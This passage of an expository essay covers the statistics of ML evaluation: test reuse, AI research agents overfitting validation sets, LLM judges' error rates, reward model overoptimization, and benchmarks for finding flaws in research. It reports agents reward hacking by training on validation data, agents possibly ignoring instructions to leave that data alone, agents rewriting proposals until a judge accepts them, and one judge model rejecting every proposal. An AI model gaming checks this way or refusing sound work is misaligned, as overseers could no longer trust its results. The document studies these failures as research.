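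A good step size is hard to guess before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares each new submission with the best so far, example by example, and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. They tried this version on 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Its ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own. That contest had seen little overfitting, meaning that scores were not much better on the reused data than on new data, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use.

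### Years of reuse did less harm than the theory allows

By 2019, researchers had been choosing between image classifiers by their scores on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3–15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11–14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

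The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, even though they came after the most rounds of tuning. If overfitting to the old test sets had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. The order of the models barely changed, and each point of progress on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Scores on the old test sets overstated the models' accuracy but mostly put the models in the right order, which is what matters when someone claims an improvement.

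New test sets always differ a little from the old ones, so it is hard to tell what caused a drop in scores. Kaggle contests avoid this problem because Kaggle usually splits the test data at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the contest, and a private part, whose scores it reveals only at the end. Also in 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little sign of overfitting, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Where the best submissions did show some, the effect was usually below 1% in accuracy.

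An effect of that size hardly matters when methods differ by ten points, but it could account for all of a 1% gain. The contests with large differences had not split their data at random or had very small test sets, one with only 90 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Some current benchmarks are far smaller. The ARC Prize, a contest on abstract visual puzzles, had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The contest's organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if contestants had fixed all 10,000 submissions in advance, the formula for fixed questions would guarantee only that each score was accurate to within about 25 points.

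Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the limited harm. Researchers who use a test set only to see whether a new method clearly beats the old best are, in effect, following the Ladder by hand. Another explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. A researcher may see thousands of scores, but the chosen method can often be described by a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a learning rate. A description of k bits can specify at most 2^k different methods, so if k is small, it can encode few accidental details of the test set.

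### A test with research agents

This explanation is difficult to test on people because they cannot forget the scores they have seen, but an AI agent can start again with no memory. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu used AI agents to test the explanation on eight datasets, covering census records, gene expression, text, images and human preferences. Every agent was a copy of Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic.

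An agent called the explorer looked for the best way to train a model. After each attempt, it could see its score on the validation data, but not the data itself. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent read its records and compressed the method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). A third agent, the reproducer, got only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It followed the prompt to train a model, which the researchers then tested on the validation data. If the explorer's gain had depended on chance features of the validation data, the reproducer's model should not have shown the same gain.

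The explorers produced 41 such checkpoints. At 38 of them, the reproducer with a 32-token prompt came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. The three failures were on the two image classification datasets, where the prompt left out too much detail. Reproducers given an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts contained real information. The explorers' scores on held-out data stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets.

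In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues used a version of the Ladder that gave the explorer only a single bit of feedback per attempt, "improved" or "not improved". On all eight datasets, explorers with this feedback did as well on held-out data as explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better.

One-bit feedback also gives a usable guarantee. The researchers allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. The guaranteed margin of error grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 5,000 validation examples, the seventh improvement's score is within 4.7 points of its true value, and a tighter formula for classification reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The differences they observed were at most 1.9 points.

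The guarantee for short prompts is much weaker. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the guarantee for a 32-token prompt allows an error of about 20 points. The main evidence for the compression explanation is therefore the reproducers' success rather than the guarantee.

**When the agents had the validation data.** Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. They also shrank the validation set for five of the eight datasets, and in two of these they added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. The agents had usually trained their models on the validation examples, so this was more a case of reward hacking than an effect of repeated testing.

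The reproducers, now with 128-token prompts, could not recover these gains. If a failure to reproduce counts as a flag, this check flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64, for 100% recall and 86% precision.

The agents got the data and the aggressive instruction together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Agents with the same instruction but access only to scores might have behaved quite differently. Claude may also have seen some of the public datasets during training, although the researchers found no sign that this affected the results.

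A reproducer passed if it came within 5% of the explorer's score, so a false gain of 1% would have gone undetected. The study is good evidence that agents don't produce large false gains when they have large validation sets and no direct access to them. Whether a particular 1% gain is genuine still depends on the seeds and the size of the test set.

### What to do about it

The threshold for accepting a change should be set before the first run and should reflect how many changes the agent will try. In the example with 100 useless changes, testing each one at the 0.01% level instead of the 1% level keeps the chance of any false acceptance at about 1%. It also raises the required gain in a single run from 0.93% to 1.5%, so a change that truly saves 1% would pass only 11% of the time. With four runs per change, it would pass 90% of the time, but the search would use four times as much compute.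 Running each change once and repeating only the few that look best usually takes less compute.

Hu and Tang also found evidence against using strict tests at every step of a search. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tried reliably beat the rule of keeping whatever scored better. With 16 test items, a standard significance test at the 5% level rejected so many good changes that the search lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question-sorting task. It is probably better to use a loose rule during the search and a strict test at the end.

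The retest needs new seeds, and someone other than the agent should choose them, since an agent that picks its own seeds can pick lucky ones. People have also used new runs to check speed records claimed by agents. Where the training data can vary, as in Sahu and Pandey's experiments, the retest should also include newly collected data.

During the search, the agent should learn only as much about the validation data as it needs. One bit per attempt was enough in Bertran and colleagues' experiments. The validation examples should be stored where the agent cannot read them, because it may not follow a written instruction to leave them alone. The limits on attempts and improvements also have to be set before the search begins, or the guarantee no longer holds.

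The final score should come from data that nobody has used to make a choice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a search for better prompts in work on AI-written medical notes. The search found gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations, but they did not appear on 47 held-out ones. Before a later search, the team measured the existing prompts on the held-out set. They used that set once at the end of the search and released nothing because the new prompts were no better. If several methods remain at the end of a search, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends first freezing the shortlist, then reporting an uncertainty that covers both the selection and the noise in the test.

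Testing on a small set of unused items removes the bias but not the noise. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 test items, scoring the first and current instructions on 64 new items reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, but that error was still as large as a typical gain. If two methods give different results on 10% of the test items, reliably detecting a gain of one percentage point takes nearly 8,000 items.

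## How accurate a judge must be to be useful

Carefully retesting every claim takes too many resources when agents submit thousands of them, so a judge that uses fewer resources usually decides which claims to retest. The probability that a claim it approves is genuine depends on the judge's error rates and on the share of submitted claims that are genuine.

### What share of accepted claims is genuine

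Suppose agents submit 1,000 proposals, and 50 of them are genuine improvements. A language model judge that accepts 80% of the genuine improvements and 10% of the other proposals will accept 40 genuine improvements and 95 others. The judge classifies 89.5% of the proposals correctly, compared with 95% for a program that rejects everything, and only about 30% of the 135 proposals it accepts are genuine improvements.

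Let b be the base rate, a the share of genuine claims that the judge accepts, and f the share of other claims that it accepts. Then

genuine share of accepted claims = b·a / (b·a + (1 − b)·f)

Odds make the calculation easier. Before any check, the odds that a proposal is genuine are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The judge's approval multiplies them by a/f, which is 8 here, so they become 8 to 19.

Now someone re-runs the 135 accepted proposals. The re-run passes 90% of genuine proposals and 5% of false ones, and its errors are independent of the judge's. About 36 genuine proposals and 5 false ones remain, so the genuine share rises to about 88%. The judge has saved 865 re-runs but rejected 10 genuine proposals, and the re-run rejects another 4.

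| Base rate | Genuine share after the judge | Genuine share after judge and re-run | Highest f at which the judge alone reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 59% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 30% | 88% | 0.5% |
| 16% | 60% | 96% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% | 8.9% |

The 16% row uses the base rate that Shi and colleagues found among the changes that speedrun agents took for improvements.

When genuine claims are rare, reducing false acceptances matters much more than reducing false rejections. At a base rate of 5%, a judge that accepted every genuine proposal but still accepted 10% of the others would raise the genuine share of accepted proposals only from 30% to 34%. Halving the false acceptance rate to 5% instead would raise that share to 46%.

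The 88% also depends on the re-run's errors being independent of the judge's. If the judge accepted a proposal because a lucky seed raised its score, a re-run with the same seed will pass it too. If the re-run passed half of the judge's 95 false acceptances, the genuine share would be 43%.

### Correcting an observed acceptance rate

Nobody knows the base rate in advance. What people can observe is the acceptance rate p, which mixes correct and false acceptances:

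p = a·b + f·(1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (p − f) / (a − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The 2026 paper *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives it in the same way for language model judges. In the example, the correction gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%, the true base rate.

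The uncorrected rate of 13.5% is too high because false claims are common and the judge accepts some of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the bias reverses when most claims are genuine, because false rejections then outnumber false acceptances. With these error rates, it reverses when more than a third of claims are genuine.

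To use the formula, someone has to measure a and f on claims that people have established as genuine or false, and a small set of such labels leaves a lot of uncertainty. With labels for 100 genuine and 100 false claims, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, almost as large as the 5% estimate itself. Nearly all of this error comes from uncertainty in f, because f applies to 95% of the proposals. Labelling 1,000 false claims instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to about 2 points. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a few labels of each type, perhaps ten, and using them to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two types.

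Errors also grow when a and f are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. It can even take an impossible value. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

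Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used a model as a judge more successfully in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms, each pair from two reviewers of the same paper, and decide whether both made the same point. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. After correction for these errors, about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% from two human reviewers. The error rates imply that the uncorrected figures were about 21% and 6%, so the correction roughly halved the figure for human reviewers but barely changed the one for AI reviewers.

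The share of genuine claims can differ between the labelled set and the new one, but a and f must be the same in both. That is doubtful if the new claims come from a different agent, because an agent that writes more convincing papers may raise f.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference estimates the base rate without estimating each error rate separately. It requires human labels on a random sample of the claims in question. For a machine learning claim, a "human label" would be the result of a careful retest that people supervised.

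Suppose the judge accepts 13.5% of 10,000 claims. People retest another 200 from the same source and find that 12, or 6%, are genuine. The judge accepts 30 of those 200, or 15%. The basic method takes the judge's rate on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one:

13.5% + (6% − 15%) = 4.5%

With error rates as high as in the running example, this is worse than ignoring the judge. The variance is about twice that of the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human estimate and gives the judge only as much weight, λ, as it deserves:

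estimate = 6% + λ · (13.5% − 15%)

The judge accepted a slightly higher share of the 200 claims than of the 10,000, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many genuine ones. The formula therefore lowers the estimate, to 5.6% at the best weight of about 0.28. At that weight, the estimate is at most as precise as one from about 250 human labels alone, however many claims the judge reads.

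Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased if the labelled claims come from a different mix than the unlabelled ones. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works in that case if the judge's error rates stay the same, so it is suitable when people want to reuse labels. Prediction-powered inference is safer when a new agent may have changed the error rates and people can label a fresh random sample.

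### Why a judge may save at most half of the labels

A gain from 200 labels to 250 is small, and a better judge would help more. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that under certain conditions no method can do better than double the value of the human labels. Their setting is the evaluation of a new model by an older one, with these assumptions:

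- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- People label a random sample, and the estimate of the model's score must be unbiased.
- The method treats the judge as a black box and does not model how its errors depend on the question.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the new model's answers are.

The proof first shows that the largest possible gain is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. It then shows that r² cannot exceed one half.

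An example explains the factor of two. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. Its verdicts are most informative if it rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Every answer it accepts is then correct, but each of the 20 it rejects is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the model and judge both have accuracy b, the remaining variance is 1/(2b) of the original, which is equivalent to having 2b times as many labels. That factor is 1.8 here, and it approaches 2 as accuracy approaches 100%.

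The limit also applies to the 1,000 proposals if one counts false claims instead of genuine ones. False claims make up 95% of the proposals, and the judge is right on only 89.5%. To escape the limit, it would have to be right on more than 95%, the accuracy of a program that rejects every proposal.

A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, it can reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. A judge can be this accurate when it evaluates an old, much weaker model, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A metric check with many seeds may be accurate enough, since running a finished optimizer is easier than inventing one. Choosing which examples to label strategically instead of at random can also help a little.

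In experiments on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found that judges with yes-or-no verdicts cut the number of expensive labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The saving was often well under half. However, the theorem is about the number of labels needed to estimate an average, and halving that number may still be worthwhile.

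A judge that is often wrong can still rank models well if its errors are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge on MMLU that was right 60% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong answer at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B, used as a judge, was right 79% of the time but got the order of the top ten badly wrong. Random errors affect all the models alike and average out over many questions, whereas systematic errors can favour some models.

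### How to tell systematic errors from noise

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has developed a statistical framework for finding such errors. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it in *Skewed Score* with simulated data about a researcher called Florence. Two language models, A and B, each answer the same 50 questions. Florence and an automated grader both give every answer a score from 1 to 10. Florence then fits the model

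underlying score = β₀ + β₁ · grader + β₂ · model

where "grader" is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for Florence, and "model" is +1 for A and −1 for B. The fitting program also estimates the cut-off points that turn the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10. If β₁ is −0.5, for example, the automated grader's underlying score for an answer is on average one unit lower than Florence's. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient.

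In the simulated data, the automated grader was harsher than Florence (β₁ was negative) and model A was better than model B (β₂ was positive). Neither range included zero. The grader's harshness did not affect the comparison between the models because it applied equally to both.

A grader's preference for one model would affect the comparison between models A and B. To check for such a preference, Florence adds a second automated grader, from B's model family, and estimates a separate coefficient for each combination of grader and model. The grader from A's family appears to favour A's answers over B's, but the ranges for the two estimates overlap, so she would need more data to be confident.

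Ordinary agreement statistics cannot separate bias from noise. In another simulation, the graders' agreement score was below zero, meaning they agreed less than expected by chance. When Florence removed each grader's estimated harshness, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement was therefore systematic, and she could correct for it without collecting more grades.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, the method also handles pass-or-fail verdicts and counts of mistakes. Someone testing a judge of research could add variables for a paper's length or the model that wrote it. But the method finds only the biases that its variables describe, and it cannot detect a flaw that the judge and the human graders all miss.

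### Why several judges help less than they seem to

If three judges each accept 20% of bad claims and their errors are independent, all three accept a bad claim 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If their errors coincide completely, all three accept it 20% of the time. Requiring all three to accept a claim can also reject more genuine ones. If each judge accepts 80% of genuine claims and the errors are independent, only 51% of genuine claims pass all three.

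Real judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

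effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

where k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. For nine judges it gives 2.18. With r at 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote did no better than the best single judge, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. People also disagreed about many of the items, but differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

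Repeated votes from one model add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations from 0.66 to 0.97 between such votes on deliberately difficult comparisons. Five votes from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combinations of different model families also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

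Yang and colleagues predict the accuracy of repeated votes with a model in which each item has its own probability of error, so nearly every vote on some items is wrong. With a correlation of 0.39 between the three judges above, the model implies that they unanimously accept about 7% of bad claims, roughly eight times the rate for independent judges.

Errors shared between a judge and the model it judges may be a bigger problem for more accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. A model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself,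 especially those from the same developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models and decision models, another kind of automated judge, make correlated errors. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when a shared error is also consistent with a judge's other answers, there is no contradiction to detect. Finding such an error requires comparing the verdicts with an outside source of truth.

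Adding a different kind of check is probably better than adding another language model. In the example with 1,000 proposals, a second judge with the same error rates would raise the genuine share of accepted proposals from 30% to 77% if its errors were independent of the first judge's, but would leave it at 30% if their errors coincided. A re-run uses evidence that a reader of the paper does not have. Human reviewers also raise different criticisms from AI reviewers. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, criticisms from an AI reviewer and a human matched about 5% of the time, not much more often than those from two humans.

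### What happens when agents optimise against a judge

The judge's error rates, treated as fixed so far, can change if agents learn what the judge accepts. Suppose an agent submits each proposal up to ten times, rewriting it after each rejection, and each version of a false proposal has an independent 10% chance of acceptance. About 65% of the false proposals eventually pass, along with nearly all the genuine ones. The share of accepted proposals that are genuine falls from 30% to about 7%.

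Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied stronger optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a language model trained to score answers as people would. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" scores in place of human labels. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against these imperfect judges. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest.

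At first, the true score rose along with the judge's score. With further optimisation the true score fell, while the judge's score continued to rise. For best-of-n, the true score followed

true score = d · (α − β·d)

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β depend on the judge. The true score peaks when d is α/(2β). In best-of-n, d grows slowly, from about 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with β·log d in place of β·d.

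A model could reach higher true scores when its judge was larger or trained on more data. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving far from its original version did not raise the true score it could reach at a given distance.

Independent bell-curve noise in the judge's scores cannot explain the fall in the true score, because the true score would still rise with the judge's score on average, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had a different form or that something else was involved. For example, optimisation may find answers that the judge systematically overrates.

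Training a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these direct methods. Correcting for the tendency to reward long answers did not stop the score from declining and may have made the decline worse.

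Anyone who trains an agent against a judge therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates again on the trained agent's claims, using labels that were not used in training. Suppose training raises f from 10% to 40%, while a and the base rate stay the same. The judge now accepts 42% of proposals, and fewer than 10% of those are genuine. With the old error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula would estimate the base rate at 46% instead of 5%, wrongly suggesting that the share of genuine proposals had risen about ninefold.

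## Experiments that ask models to find flaws in research

To measure a judge's error rates, researchers need examples whose flaws they already know. They can plant a flaw in sound research, or collect papers in which someone has found a real one. Planting a flaw takes less work, and researchers know exactly where it is, but it may be easier or harder to notice than the mistakes people actually make.

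### Choosing between a sound plan and a flawed copy

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,858 pairs of plans for machine learning experiments. One plan in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is a copy with a single planted flaw. A model reads the research question and both plans, then has to pick the more methodologically sound plan.

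The plans come from 981 papers that three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, selected for talks or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the facts of an important experiment from each paper, such as its data, metric and controls, and marked missing details as unspecified. A model then wrote up these facts as a plan of about 1,000 words. Finally, Opus 4.6 proposed a flaw and edited the plan to introduce it. The median edit changed 2% of the text, or roughly 20 words.

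The researchers used further model calls to check each pair. The edit had to differ from everything the paper describes and change the experiment someone would run. A reader had to be able to detect the flaw without seeing the paper, and the edit could not contain odd wording that gave the flaw away. If a pair failed a check, the researchers tried to repair it once and discarded it if it still failed.

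The flaws fall into eight categories, including these:

- **Confounded comparison** (20.5% of pairs): something else changes along with the method under test, as when a new optimizer also gets a different network.
- **Unfair comparison:** one method gets an advantage, such as more tuning.
- **Measurement mismatch:** the metric or baseline does not fit the claim, as when someone tests a claim about training time by counting steps.
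- **Blocked mechanism:** the setup removes the situation in which the method would help.
- **Unmet theoretical prerequisite** (7.8%): the experiment relies on a theorem whose conditions do not hold, like AMSGrad's guarantee on a neural network.
- **Data leakage** (2.8%): the method uses information it should not have, such as held-out examples.

Each model judges every pair twice, with the order of the plans swapped, and succeeds only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9%. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, declined to answer 7.8% of pairs and succeeded on 79.6% of the rest.

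The order in which the plans were presented mattered a lot for some models. Opus 4.6 chose the sound plan in about 66% of single presentations, but it chose that plan in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It gave different answers in the two orders for 47% of pairs. When its two answers agreed, they were right about 80% of the time, so it is safer to ask a model in both orders and distrust answers that disagree.

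When a model was right in only one order, the sound plan often came first in that order. To check whether these correct answers were lucky guesses, Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the explanations behind them. In 85.5% of 8,781 cases, the explanation identified the planted flaw and why it mattered. Yet the model that gave the explanation missed or excused the same flaw when the plans were swapped. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

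Models' reasons for choosing flawed plans suggest that they often notice a problem but give it too little weight. One model preferred a plan that let information about the correct answers leak into image captions, because the plan disclosed the leak while the original left the procedure unspecified. Another took a plan's agreement with common practice as evidence that it was sound. A third criticized a plan because it left failed cases out of a success rate, but praised the same choice when the order of the plans was reversed. Models also repeated a flawed plan's justification or relied on incorrect recall of the original paper.

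On 896 difficult pairs, models did better when told that one plan was flawed, and better still when told the category of flaw. A real reviewer would not have this information. However, models also improved when given separate reviews of both plans with the criticisms sorted by severity, which a reviewing system could provide.

Opus 5's overall accuracy was 77.9%, but some of the benchmark's pairs have no reliable right answer. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs. After correcting for the large number of difficult pairs in this sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid. For most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. Opus 5's accuracy on the valid pairs was about 87% if it guessed on the other 14%, or 77.9% if it picked the original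 plan equally often on valid and invalid pairs.

The researchers also removed pairs that certain models had solved in both orders, which lowers Opus 5's 77.9% score by an unknown amount. For example, if they removed as many pairs as they kept, and Opus 5 could solve all the removed ones, it would score 89% on the full set. The 77.9% is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but it does not estimate how often a model would catch an ordinary flaw.

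Both corrections would raise the figure, but the task is easier than reviewing because a reviewer does not normally have a sound copy of the same plan for comparison. When models instead gave each plan a separate score from 0 to 100, Opus 5 scored the original higher in 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse this way than when it could compare the plans.

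### Approving or rejecting a single proposal

A judge that decides which of an agent's ideas deserve computing time usually sees one proposal at a time. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in this role on 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, staying close to the original wording and leaving out the results. Each extract was then split into claims and kept only if the paper supported at least 70% of them.

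ICLR's reviewers had scored the papers for soundness from 1 to 4. Ho and colleagues labeled 641 proposals with an average of 3 or more as sound and 458 with an average of 2 or less as unsound. They left out papers with averages in between and papers on which the reviewers disagreed.

All 12 models erred towards approval. On average, they approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. Approval was therefore weak evidence that a proposal was sound, since 58% of all the proposals were sound, compared with about 63% of the approved ones.

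Under a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, the models accepted only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. Approval became more informative, because the share of approved proposals that were sound rose to about 72%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Opus 4.6 did best, accepting 66.4% of the sound proposals and rejecting 72.2% of the unsound ones.

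The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had read the whole paper, so a low soundness score may reflect a weakness in the results that no one could have seen in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models received. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, and the models tested are well behind those of late 2026.

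The wording of a request can also make a model too cautious. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems about 40 research questions, and whether anyone had already studied each one. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. Without that restriction, it said so plainly in only 8% of its answers. Most of the others acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having already covered most of it.

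More capable models made better yes-or-no judgements but had a larger gap between those judgements and their ordinary answers. Zyskind largely closed the gap by building each answer from the yes-or-no judgement and separate checks of the cited papers. With this method, the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8% to 95%. A free-form review can therefore poorly reflect the verdict a model would give if asked directly.

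### Planted errors in finished papers

Finished papers contain results and calculations as well as a plan, so there is more to check. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well models find errors in policy evaluation papers, which estimate the effects of laws, taxes or subsidies. They had used AI to generate 1,000 such papers and could not afford to have skilled people review them all.

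The researchers first wrote a codebook, called CRED, of the errors that such a paper can contain, and then measured what share of known errors each automated verifier found. A paper might report, for example, that its data were downloaded from the US Census Bureau and that a certain kind of regression showed a significant effect of 15 percentage points. Any part of that statement could be false, and a good verifier should catch the parts that are.

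About eighteen months before the September 2026 version of the study, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price at which a verifier could find half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% applies to papers with one planted error each, and recall fell when a paper contained more than one. The verifiers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers a person still needed to check.

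Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision in a separate test, in which an expert judged the findings. For that test they used an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so there is no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall. The 99% figure also covers only the types of error in the codebook, which they do not consider complete.

### Real errors in published papers

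SPOT, a benchmark from 2025, consists of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the authors, and often the reviewers, missed. Each error was serious enough to cause a correction or retraction. According to *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91. The other models found almost none. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same error again.

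The 6.1% may understate o3's precision, because a correct finding counts as a false alarm if nobody had recorded that error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) avoided this problem by having experts judge each finding directly. They confirmed 263 of the 316 potential mistakes that a checker based on GPT-5 had found in published AI papers, a precision of 83.2%. That checker used a different model and looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations and tables, so the scoring method explains only part of the difference.

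In mathematics, a counterexample can settle whether a finding is correct. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports on an AI search for counterexamples in preprints. The search found at least one in about 64% of 656 papers from before August 2026. Most of these concerned a gap in the literal wording or an error that was simple to fix, and only 6% of the papers needed a central claim reworked. Of 137 papers from August and September, only two (1.5%) had a major error. Many mathematicians now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which may partly explain the drop.

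Deciding which flagged issues matter may be a bigger problem than finding them. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an exercise in which *The Economist* and the verification company Refine checked 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Several models, with a brief human check for serious errors, flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. A reader of such a list would still have to find the few issues that change a paper's conclusion, and the explanations in *Tampered ML* suggest that models are weak at this.

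The same article describes an experiment that the economist Alexis Akira Toda ran on theory papers. Toda found that AI makes checking a suspected flaw less work but cannot yet reliably replace the person who finds it. Reviewers and conference chairs have also had mixed experiences. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* cites a survey in which 46.6% agreed that the AI found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

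Findings are easier to confirm when the model can compare the paper with something else, such as its code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare the text of 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial findings count as failures. Most discrepancies were missing code or differences between the described method and the program, but the agent also found technical bugs and serious methodological problems.

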